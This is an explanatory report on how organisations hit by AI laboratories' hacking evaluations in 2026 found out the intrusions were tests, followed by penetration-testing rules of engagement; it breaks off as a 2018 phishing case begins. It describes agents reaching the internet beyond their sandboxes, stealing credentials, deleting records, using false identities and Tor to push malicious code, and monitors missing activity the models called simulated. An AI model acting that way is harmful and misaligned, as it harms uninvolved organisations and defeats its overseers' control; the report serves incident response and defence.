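# Deconfliction of AI tests: how an organisation hit by a laboratory's agent can find out quickly that it was a test

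## What it means to recognise an incident as a test

AI laboratories test how well their models can break into computer systems, and in 2026 some of those tests reached the real systems of uninvolved organisations. Most of these organisations either noticed nothing or could not tell who was behind the intrusion. Deconfliction means quickly finding out whether activity that looks hostile is part of a known test or friendly operation, so that those affected can respond appropriately.

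An organisation that finds an autonomous intruder working through thousands of actions in its systems over a weekend can call the police, disconnect services that customers depend on, or ask a laboratory whether the intruder belongs to it. Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets, faced this choice in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that an AI agent had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, and that the company did not know which model powered the agent. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, rebuilt the compromised machines and went to law enforcement. The agent came from a test at the AI laboratory OpenAI, but the two companies did not make the connection until 20 July, four days after the disclosure.

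### The terms

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can or will do, and a run is one attempt at it. The evaluations that matter here measure hacking skill. A common kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a secret, called the flag. All the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) occurred during such challenges. Laboratories often run hacking evaluations without the safeguards in their public products, to measure the most a model can do. A model under evaluation may therefore be less restrained than the same model when a customer uses it.

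An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the runs in its incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A run of that length can start on a Friday evening and finish before staff return to work.

The agent works in a sandbox, a computing environment that the operator isolates from its own infrastructure and from the public internet. The isolation is sometimes incomplete by design. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the July incident that some of its workloads had to install software or read web pages, so its research environment gave them controlled routes for doing so.

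The operator is the laboratory, institute or contractor that runs the evaluation. Two organisations can share the role. For example, the contractor Irregular built the environments from which Anthropic's models reached the internet, and neither company knew that the environments allowed internet access.

An affected organisation is an outside body whose systems or staff the agent reached without that body's consent, whether or not it was the agent's target. One organisation in Anthropic's incidents was a security company that had no part in the model's task. Its automatic scanner had picked up software that the model published.

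An indicator is a trace that organisations can compare with each other, such as an address, a hostname, an account name, or the fingerprint of a stolen credential (a short code computed from a password or access key, which two parties can compare without revealing the credential itself). Defenders ordinarily use indicators to identify, trace and block attacks, and *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, by Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, reviews this use. In deconfliction, indicators also link two investigations. If an operator and an affected organisation hold the same unusual trace, they are probably looking at the same incident.

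### Detection, attribution and reporting

The US Department of Defense's instruction on cyber red teams (groups that play the attacker) requires the department's components to report test activity, partly to "deconflict" it from "real-world adversarial activities" (DoD, 2024). Commercial testers use the word in much the same way. SpecterOps, a company that makes software for red teams, describes the usual case as one in which a system owner sees an alert, cannot tell whether the testers caused it, and asks them.

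Recognising an incident as a test is easy to confuse with three related tasks. The first is detection, which means finding out that something is wrong. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is guidance from the US standards agency NIST. It defines an event as any observable occurrence on computing assets. When events have bad consequences, analysts work out whether an incident has occurred. They can do this without knowing where the activity came from.

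Attribution means finding out who was responsible. An organisation can finish deconfliction without it. If the only red team with permission to attack says the activity isn't theirs, it was not a test, though the attacker may never be identified. Attribution can also leave open whether the activity was a test, because a laboratory's hostname in a log could come from a test, a customer misusing the laboratory's model, or an intruder inside the laboratory. Hugging Face had worked out that its attacker was an AI agent, but the possible explanations in its disclosure did not include a laboratory's own test. It listed only a hosted model with its safeguards broken and an unrestricted open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download.

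Incident reporting means telling an authority about the incident. It may be legally required and may bring help, but the police can tell the organisation whether the incident was a test only if they know who is testing or think to ask.

### Four questions and four intervals

To deconflict an intrusion, the affected organisation needs answers to four questions:

1. Is it a test?
2. Whose test is it?
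3. Is it still running?
4. What did it touch?

One operator's confirmation, if backed by evidence, is enough to establish that the activity is a test. A denial is much less useful, partly because there are many possible operators. A company under a penetration test has one red team to ask, whereas an organisation facing an unknown agent would need to hear from every laboratory, institute and contractor that might be running an evaluation. An operator may also not know everything its own agents have done. Anthropic searched about 141,000 runs in July 2026 and found three incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts, where a fourth incident turned up in August. If the organisations in that fourth case had called Anthropic in late July, it might well have told them, honestly but wrongly, that the agent was not its own.

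The operator's name matters because the operator controls the run. It can be hard to establish whether the test is still going, because an evaluation usually consists of many runs. In Anthropic's most serious case, agents in four separate runs of one evaluation attacked the same company, so the end of one run would have been little evidence that the test was over.

The affected organisation has its own logs of what the agent touched. Hugging Face, for example, worked from more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI models to separate real impact from decoy activity. The operator has the transcript, a step-by-step record of the agent's commands and their results. Investigators who have both can check the logs against the transcript.

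Speed, in turn, has four parts:

- *Contact to detection* runs from the agent's first contact with the organisation's systems until the organisation learns that something is wrong.
- *Detection to source* runs from there until the organisation knows that the activity came from a test, and whose.
- *Source to stop* ends when the operator has halted every run involved.
- *Stop to full account* ends when the operator has told the organisation what the agent reached, took and changed.

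Time to recognition is the sum of contact to detection and detection to source.

The moments do not always fall in this order. When the operator discovers the problem first, the organisation learns of the intrusion and its origin from the same notice. The time from detection to source is then close to zero, which looks like excellent performance, but the whole delay came earlier, between contact and detection. The run may also have finished long before the notice. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January 2026, so at least six months passed before the company could have told anyone whose test it was. In such a case, the time from source to stop is zero because there is nothing left to stop.

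The time from detection to source also combines two delays, the wait before the organisation asks about the alert and the wait for an answer. SpecterOps's software records when the alert fired, when the client asked the testers about it, and when the testers answered. If several hours pass between the alert and the question, the company suggests, the defenders may be getting their notifications late or working through a backlog. An organisation hit by an escaped AI agent can lose far more time before it asks, because it may not occur to anyone there that a laboratory is involved. A published telephone number doesn't shorten that first delay, because it helps only once somebody has a reason to call.

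### Who knows what

How hard deconfliction is depends mostly on what each side knows at the start.

| | The organisation knows of the activity | The organisation does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator knows where its test is acting** | A penetration test with consent: people on both sides can match an alert to the test | The operator has found the escape in its records but has not yet reached the organisation: Anthropic in late July 2026 |
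| **The operator does not know** | An intruder of unknown origin: Hugging Face on 16 July 2026 | Nobody is looking: Anthropic's first three incidents before its review |

In an ordinary penetration test, professionals attack a client by agreement, under rules of engagement that fix the targets, dates, limits and contacts. The client usually doesn't tell its technical defenders about the test. Lang's *Red Team Engagement Guide* (2019) advises a point of contact on the client's side to ask the testers whether they caused an alert, and to consider stepping in before the defenders reboot critical systems or wipe and reinstall machines. Under the policy in *How the Red Team Operates*, from the software company GitLab, only designated staff can get an answer, by asking in private channels. Anyone else who asks gets a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies a test. In both cases, someone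 in the organisation can find out with one message whether an incident is a test.

The target of an escaped AI evaluation never agreed to a test, so it has no contact and no test dates to check an alert against. The operator has a record of the run but may not have read it. OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face about the intrusion was a customer's enquiry about whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

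Anthropic's incidents began with even less information. The two organisations that the company reached had not detected the activity, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's public disclosure. It sent notices on 27 July but was still trying to reach the third organisation three days later. An operator that knows exactly what happened can still be unable to tell the affected organisation if it lacks a working contact there.

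An incident has been recognised as a test once it reaches the top left cell of the table, and how it gets there depends on which cell it starts in. Hugging Face needed a way to get its question to the right operator among many. Anthropic, once it knew, needed an address where someone would answer. If neither side has noticed anything, a directory or hotline cannot help, because nobody knows there is anything to ask. Someone first has to read the logs, and the operator is better placed to do this because it knows that an agent was at work.

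Until it gets an answer, the affected organisation has good reason to treat the intruder as hostile. GitLab tells its staff to treat all suspicious activity this way, even though some of it will come from the company's own red team. The case is stronger when the organisation has not agreed to a test. Shutting out a harmless test loses some hours of work or service, but waiting for a laboratory to ring back may give those hours to a criminal. So the organisation should begin containing the intrusion while deconfliction is still under way.

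### What speed buys

Recognising an incident as a test helps most while the run is still active. An affected organisation can remove an agent from its own systems, but it cannot reach the machine that the agent runs on. OpenAI's agents shared stolen credentials across runs, so an agent in a later run could use them to return. Only OpenAI, as the operator, could stop this. It halted the evaluation's active runs and then blocked any further ones.

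Early contact with the operator also narrows the clean-up. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew about and, as a precaution, began replacing its secrets more widely. An operator can search its transcripts and stored files for the credentials its agents took, and may find victims nobody had thought of. OpenAI found that its agents had been storing material from the attack in a customer's account at another company's service.

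Until an incident is recognised as a test, police may spend time looking for a criminal group that does not exist. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

These gains mostly disappear for runs that ended months ago. The organisations still got an account of what happened, which is how those that had noticed nothing first learned that anyone had been inside their systems.

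Recognising an incident as a test quickly does not undo the harm. Nelson and colleagues use a definition of an incident from US law, which covers occurrences that put information or systems at risk "without lawful authority", whether or not anyone meant harm. A penetration test with consent has that authority, but an escaped evaluation does not, so it remains an incident even after everyone has recognised it as a test. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, but Hugging Face still had to rebuild its machines. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

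Stolen material may also spread beyond the operator. OpenAI's agents sent some of their results through public paste services, websites where people post text for others to open. An access key that has passed through such a site needs replacing regardless of who took it.

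## How long recognition took in the AI test incidents of 2026

Hugging Face took about two days to notice the agents in its systems and another seven to learn that they came from an OpenAI test. Anthropic's first review found incidents going back to April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached in late July had noticed anything. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several laboratories, stopped its agents about three days after they first acted against outsiders. Most of these dates come from the operators. A delay of days can also become one of months if it is measured from a different starting point.

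### OpenAI and Hugging Face

| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Staff trace a security alert to an evaluation and let the run continue |
| 5 to 7 July | | Staff find that an intruder controls an internal server, rebuild it and resume evaluations |
| 11 July | Agents get into production systems unnoticed | Nobody knows |
| 13 July | The company has detected and contained the intrusion | Nobody knows |
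| 16 July | The company discloses the attack, source unknown, and says it has told the police | |
| 17 July | An enquiry arrives from OpenAI | Staff ask, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | An alert leads staff to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | Staff compare traces with OpenAI | Staff compare traces with Hugging Face and recognise the incident |
| 21 July | | The company discloses its role |

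OpenAI had warnings long before its agents reached Hugging Face's production systems, the machines that run the live service. OpenAI reported that, around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and found that the agents were passing messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. The on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

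Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had correctly established that hostile-looking activity came from a test, and whose test it was. This apparently reassured them. It often would be reassuring in an ordinary penetration test, but these agents were acting in ways nobody had authorised, and being part of an evaluation did not make that safe.

The agents' traffic knocked out the same server late on 4 July. Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it on 27 June. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported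 that OpenAI admitted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

Agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the intrusion continued through the weekend. Hugging Face eventually detected it with its anomaly detection system, which uses a language model to sort real signals from daily noise. The company published a reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. A web digest that quotes it, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the last recovered attacker action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Detection therefore came at most two and a half days after contact. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed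 it down.

The seven-day delay that followed happened because Hugging Face had no reason to suspect a laboratory's test, not because its analysis was slow. It used AI models to work through its logs and did in hours what it said would usually take days. It knew which credentials the intruder had touched and in what order things had happened.

OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure as news of somebody else's attack. It wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, three days before either company understood what had happened, and each held part of the evidence. The disclosure described an autonomous agent working through many short-lived sandboxes, but it contained no addresses, hostnames or account names that a laboratory could have searched for in its own records.

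The alert that finally led to recognition came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure by accounts connected with the package server. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents extended their access inside OpenAI.

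#### The match

While cleaning up, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage, at a service OpenAI calls Organization 1. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to get the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to an intrusion into its own systems. It added that its investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server.

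The two credentials showed that both companies were dealing with someone who held the same secrets. This did not prove that they faced the same incident, since stolen credentials can pass from one attacker to another, and OpenAI wrote only that the overlap made a common incident possible. The hostname was more specific because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own agents. The storage account belonged to neither company, so its appearance in both investigations was unlikely to be a coincidence.

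In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found it odd that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that no longer worked. Nobody had asked whether the intruder was a test. If the agents had stored what they stole somewhere that OpenAI did not find, or if OpenAI had reported the credentials through an automated form, the companies could have taken longer to link the intrusion to OpenAI.

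It is unclear when Hugging Face's investigators first saw the hostname, or whether they could tell from it that the server was OpenAI's. If they had it by 17 July, comparing traces that day might have saved three days, but hardly more, because the companies had no contact about the attack before then.

#### Disputed dates

News reports and the companies' own accounts do not agree on every date. Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* cites Reuters' report that the companies did not speak about the intrusion until around 20 July. OpenAI's report dates the customer enquiry to 17 July, while Willison's timeline lists it under 16 July. Reuters and OpenAI may both be right if Reuters' sources meant the first conversation about OpenAI's part in the attack. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Reuters' story contained several inaccuracies but did not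 name them.

It is also unclear when law enforcement became involved. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by the time it disclosed the incident, and Reuters' sources said that the FBI knew before OpenAI noticed anything. The FBI declined to comment for Emily Forlini's (2026) *Fortune* article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

The start date matters more for measuring the delay. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reported that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, dated the hack from 11 to 13 July. Forlini's timeline and the attacker actions that Hugging Face recovered both start on 9 July. Counting from 9 July includes the attacker's preparations on other services before it entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July.

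Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. According to OpenAI's own report, an agent used someone's exposed access token on 13 May to look for a file. On 26 May, agents used other exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small relay program there. OpenAI says the 26 May activity came from an unrelated research workload, and it has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion.

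Recognition took nine days counting from 11 July. Counting from 13 May, it took at least 68 days, and longer if Hugging Face learned about the May activity only after 20 July. The shorter figure is a fairer measure of how the companies handled the July intrusion, while the longer one better indicates how long an outside organisation can host a laboratory's agents without knowing it. The agent of 13 May was in training rather than under evaluation, so if Hugging Face had asked OpenAI that week whether it was running a test against the site, OpenAI could truthfully have said no.

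#### What outside reviewers could check

Independent reviewers have confirmed little of the recognition timeline. OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their work focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The times of OpenAI's internal alerts and the decision of 27 June to let the run continue are therefore known only from OpenAI's own account.

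According to the review, roughly 1,200 agents used the message board that began on 8 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under six days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers estimated that by the afternoon of 11 July, around 60% of the traffic on the board concerned that attack. So on the day of the break-in, OpenAI's own server held thousands of messages in which agents discussed the target by name or shared what they had taken from it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the failure as one of monitoring, since OpenAI's systems did not alert the researchers running the evaluation.

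Three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried, according to the explainer site *The Hugging Face Incident*.

OpenAI had long monitored its models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, but mainly where its own staff used the models for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations, and estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff who receive a severe alert and cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes are now also supposed to pause the activity. This rule may matter as much as the wider monitoring, because on 27 June the alert worked and responders found the evaluation that had triggered it, but the run continued.

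#### Stopping the runs and finding the others

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym the day before it made the match, so there was no delay between identifying the source and starting to stop that evaluation. Shutting down the models took longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family that drove the attack had been shut down by 23 July, but staff found another copy running at low volume and shut it down on 29 July. An affected organisation that asked on 24 July whether everything had stopped might have received a confident but slightly inaccurate answer.

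Hugging Face had a detailed account within a week of the match. OpenAI contributed to the timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July and released its own 37-page report on 26 August.

Other parties had less information. OpenAI said on 28 July that its models had got into four accounts on four services and that it would notify the services' owners. One case became public the same day, when the chief technology officer of Modal Labs, a company that rents out computing power, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a customer's assets, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The agents had first run code in that customer's workload on 9 July, 19 days earlier. Modal's own platform was not compromised, so Modal may have had little to notice. OpenAI did not state in its report when it told the customer.

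### Anthropic

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reading the transcripts of its own hacking evaluations. It halted all such evaluations that day after finding runs in which a model might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs under review. On Monday 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and its contractor Irregular.

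Once Anthropic decided to look, it took about a day to find incidents dating back as far as April. For an intrusion in April, 88 to 117 days passed before the notice of 27 July. For almost all of that time, nobody had opened the relevant transcripts. The weekend between discovery and notice added only three days, but that would have been a serious delay if the agent had still been active.

The transcripts contained strong clues from the start. Anthropic reported that in the most serious incident, the model recognised in all four runs that the system it was attacking was real, and wrote this in its reasoning. An operator who read the reasoning as it appeared could have known about the problem before the affected company did. In another incident, the model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets before it broke into one. The operator could also see that volume of outside traffic, whereas each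 target's owner could see only the share sent to their own system.

An incident at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, shows that an organisation can stop an attack well before it recognises the attack as a test. Anthropic's model uploaded a malicious package, which PyPI's automated security removed after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The removal did not require knowing who had uploaded the package. PyPI's staff learned that later, when Anthropic told them about the incident and gave them the indicators.

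Anthropic has since said it notified all affected parties, which would include the organisation it could not reach in July, but it gave no dates for the later notices.

The July review missed the fourth incident, from January, because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts. Staff found the incident in August, six to eight months after the intrusion, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. It is not known whether the organisations involved had noticed anything in the meantime.

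Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, and Anthropic reported no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the July review provided, but it does not rule out milder cases, including ones where an agent affected an organisation without doing comparable harm.

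Anthropic tested whether several kinds of monitoring would have caught these incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block a model's actions, caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the surroundings as simulated and the monitor accepted this. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning is based on agents that discussed their attack openly, so it may not apply to a model that has wrongly concluded that its target is fake.

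### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's case began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The institute was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking, and ran seven models for a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

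On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

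AISI's response was the fastest by an operator in any of the dated cases. OpenAI's staff took over five hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July, and on 27 June they did not stop them at all. AISI had the advantage of knowing about OpenAI's experience, and a proposal to a public project was easy to interpret once someone had seen it. AISI was slower to notice that anything was wrong. It acknowledged that general security monitoring had caught the traffic and that the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran. The agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days, and the alert came only because one agent used Tor.

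People outside AISI also noticed suspicious activity. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code, even though the agent had created false identities to press for its approval. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Neither is known to have realised that the code came from a government institute's test. The agent's false identities and use of Tor, which had alerted AISI, made the institute's involvement harder for those affected to discover.

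Even a correct guess at the model would have led them to the wrong organisation. Anthropic had built the model behind most of the actions, but AISI was running it, so Anthropic could have searched its own evaluations thoroughly and found nothing.

AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the GitHub users the model had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, but gave no dates for any of these notices. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

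### Meta and Google

Two more laboratories have confirmed cases. Axios reported in August that Meta had acknowledged, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models hacked real systems during testing before release. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems during tests. At least five organisations, not counting contractors such as Irregular, therefore ran tests that reached outsiders in 2026. An affected organisation that asked only OpenAI and Anthropic would have missed the other three.

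### The cases compared

The table gives the four intervals for the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases. "None" means the runs had ended, or the operator had begun stopping them, before the affected organisation learned the source.

| Case | Contact to detection | Detection to source | Source to stop | Stop to full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, from 11 July | About 2 days | 7 days | None | 7 days to Hugging Face's timeline; 37 days to OpenAI's report |
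| OpenAI and Modal's customer, from 9 July | Unknown | Unknown; public on 28 July | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Up to 3 or 4 months for the two organisations reached; unknown for the third | Close to zero for those two | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Unknown | Unknown; at least 6 months since contact | None | Unknown |
| AISI and the open-source project | About 3 days at most | Unknown; AISI gave no date of notice | None | Unknown |

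Hugging Face knew about its intruder six days before OpenAI's alert, and the open-source maintainer challenged the agent's code while AISI's run was still going. In the first three Anthropic incidents, the operator found out before the affected organisations did. Wherever the sequence is known, the affected organisation relied on the operator to learn that the activity was a test, and no organisation is known to have worked it out alone.

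Recognition came much sooner where the affected organisation had noticed the intrusion. It took nine days at Hugging Face, but months for an intrusion by an Anthropic model that dated from April. There are too few cases to treat this as a rule. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own anomaly detection, and it faced hundreds of agents that left about 17,600 recoverable actions. Anthropic's models worked alone and got in by simple means such as weak passwords, which a small organisation could easily overlook.

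One operator's disclosure also sped up recognition elsewhere. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and then found the January incident while preparing material for METR. Hugging Face had disclosed its incident five days before OpenAI's announcement, but this had no such effect, at least on OpenAI, which asked about its own data and did not look for its own agents. Other laboratories could learn from OpenAI's announcement that the cause had been an evaluation like the ones they were running.

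Most of the traces that connected the two sides helped the operator identify the affected organisation. Anthropic could identify the organisations from its transcripts, AISI could follow its agent's proposal to a public project page, and OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the files its agents had stored. The affected organisations had much less to help them identify the operator: stolen accounts, false names, and connections through other people's services. The hostname in Hugging Face's investigation is the only trace known to have pointed back to the operator, and it was there by accident.

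## Rules of engagement and the deconfliction call in penetration testing

Before a penetration test starts, the testers and their client agree in writing on what the testers may attack and whom to ask if an alert might come from the test. The client can then find out within minutes whether it did, without relying on a stray hostname. But the agreement does little for people it leaves out, as two American cases from 2018 and 2019 show.

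### What the agreement contains

Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008), in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, set out for NIST what testers and client should settle in advance. Much of it can go into an ordinary test plan. Rules of engagement contain the same information, but they also authorise actions that the client's policies usually forbid, such as breaking into a system. The main elements are:

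- *Scope.* The client lists the systems that the testers may attack and those they must leave alone, at least by network address and preferably also by name. If another company owns part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing as well.
- *Dates and hours.* Both sides know when the testers will be active.
- *Source addresses.* The testers supply the addresses of their own machines, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack.
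- *Forbidden actions.* The client states these "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation".
- *Emergency contacts.* A call plan gives current details for the main contact and the security operations centre, with a primary and an alternate contact for incidents.
- *Stopping and restarting.* The two sides agree when testing must stop and who can let it resume. Some also agree on a stop word, a phrase that halts the test at once.
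- *Authorisation letter.* The testers can carry a memo of one or two pages that describes what they may do and names someone who can confirm it.

For a covert test, the two sides also decide what happens if staff who don't know about it detect and report the activity. Scarfone and colleagues want this settled mainly so that a test does not trigger breach reports to outside bodies.

### The deconfliction call

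Suppose a company's monitoring tool reports that someone is guessing administrator passwords on a file server. If the company is under test, the call goes roughly like this:

1. The defenders see the alert and begin their normal response.
2. A named contact, often a manager to whom the defenders report, passes the details to the control team, the few people in the company who know about the test. The control team needs the exact time, the source and target addresses, and the technique, which here is password guessing.
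3. The control team asks the testers whether they did it.
4. The testers look for a matching entry in their activity log.
5. They answer "ours", "not ours" or "unknown", and the test pauses or goes on.

Companies differ in who may start the deconfliction call. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* give security directors and anyone above them a private channel that is always open for asking whether activity is a test. Managers can file a request for disclosure instead. Every covert operation also has its own channel for the staff who know about it.

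| Answer | What the testers found | What the defenders do | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | A log entry matches the time, addresses and technique | Hold back drastic steps such as wiping machines or calling the police | It goes on, or pauses if it has caused damage |
| Not ours | The log is complete for that time and has no match | Treat the activity as a real attack | It stops on the systems involved |
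| Unknown | The log has gaps, or the match is doubtful | Treat the activity as a real attack | It pauses while the testers search further |

If the testers answer that the activity is not theirs, they stop work on the affected systems, because continuing would leave new traces on machines where the defenders are trying to track an intruder. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testers keep off those systems until the client has dealt with the incident and approved a restart. Work on unaffected systems can often continue.

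#### Why the log has to be detailed

The answer to a deconfliction call can be no more precise than the testers' log. Scarfone and colleagues ask for the log to record at least the date and time, the tester's name, the address of the testing machine, the target, the tool, the command and any comments. If it recorded only the day and the tool, a tester could confirm that the team was guessing passwords that day, but not that it was guessing them on the file server the caller asked about, where a real intruder might have been doing the same thing.

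Testers who wrongly answer "ours" tell the defenders to leave a real intruder alone. That is worse than wrongly answering "not ours", which may make the company spend a day working on a server that nobody had attacked. Testers under time pressure may be tempted to claim anything that looks like their usual methods, so they should answer "ours" only when they can point to the entry.

Clock differences can hide a match even when the log is complete. Suppose the file server records the password guessing at 14:10 in universal time. The testers' machine runs on British summer time and is six minutes slow, so its log shows the same commands at 15:04. A tester who searches around 14:10 will find nothing and answer "not ours". If both sides synchronise their clocks and record the time zone, the entries match to within seconds. A close match matters when testers send hundreds of similar commands an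 hour, because a window of several minutes would contain many candidates.

Writing the log by hand is slow and error-prone, so Scarfone and colleagues recommend a script that captures every command and keystroke, though it can miss actions taken with a mouse. A complete record also protects the testers, who can use it to show that they did not cause an unrelated failure.

### Secret tests of banks

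European banks undergo long simulated attacks on their live systems that hardly anyone inside the bank knows about. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. "Threat-led" means the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm.

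The method comes from the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025). DORA and its technical standards take precedence over the framework, and according to the ECB (2025), only they are legally binding. The standards are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), whose preamble calls for at least 12 weeks of active attack.

The defenders, or blue team, are all the staff of the bank and its outside service providers who do not know about the test. People who expect an attack are more alert than usual, so without secrecy the bank would learn little about its defences in an ordinary week. The Commission therefore wants the control team, which corresponds to the white cell in a military exercise, to be as small as possible. Everyone involved uses a code name for the bank.

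Secrecy makes the test more dangerous, though. The attack could crash a payment system, and defenders who believe it is real could cut off services or call the police. TIBER-EU deals with this mainly by placing the control team at the top of the bank's escalation chain, the route by which staff pass serious incidents upwards. An alert that worries the defenders should therefore reach someone who knows about the test before anyone takes a drastic step. The control team also needs a way to learn what the bank's service providers have detected.

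The control team plans in advance how to prevent steps that would be mandatory in a real attack, such as reports to law enforcement or an outside response team. It can halt the test at any time if it fears damage. Before the attack starts, the bank assesses the risks and makes sure it can restore its systems from backups. Its contracts with the testers forbid acts such as unauthorised destruction of equipment, attacks on systems outside the scope, and threatening or bribing employees.

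A test manager from the responsible authority oversees the test. The bank needs the test manager's agreement and a strong reason before telling anyone outside the control team, for example that a defender has detected the test and might reveal it. If the bank compromises the test's safety or secrecy, the test manager can refuse to recognise the result.

The arrangement protects the bank as long as alerts go up its own escalation chain. A contractor who calls the police directly bypasses everyone who knows about the test. In both of the following failures, the alarm reached people outside the organisation that had ordered the test.

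### The fake voter-database page of 2018

On Monday 20 August 2018, a copy of a login page used by the US Democratic Party appeared on the web. The real page gave access to VoteBuilder, a national voter database that the Democratic National Committee (DNC) shares with state parties. The technology company NGP VAN ran the database. Fake login pages are a standard phishing tool for collecting the passwords of people who mistake them for the real ones.

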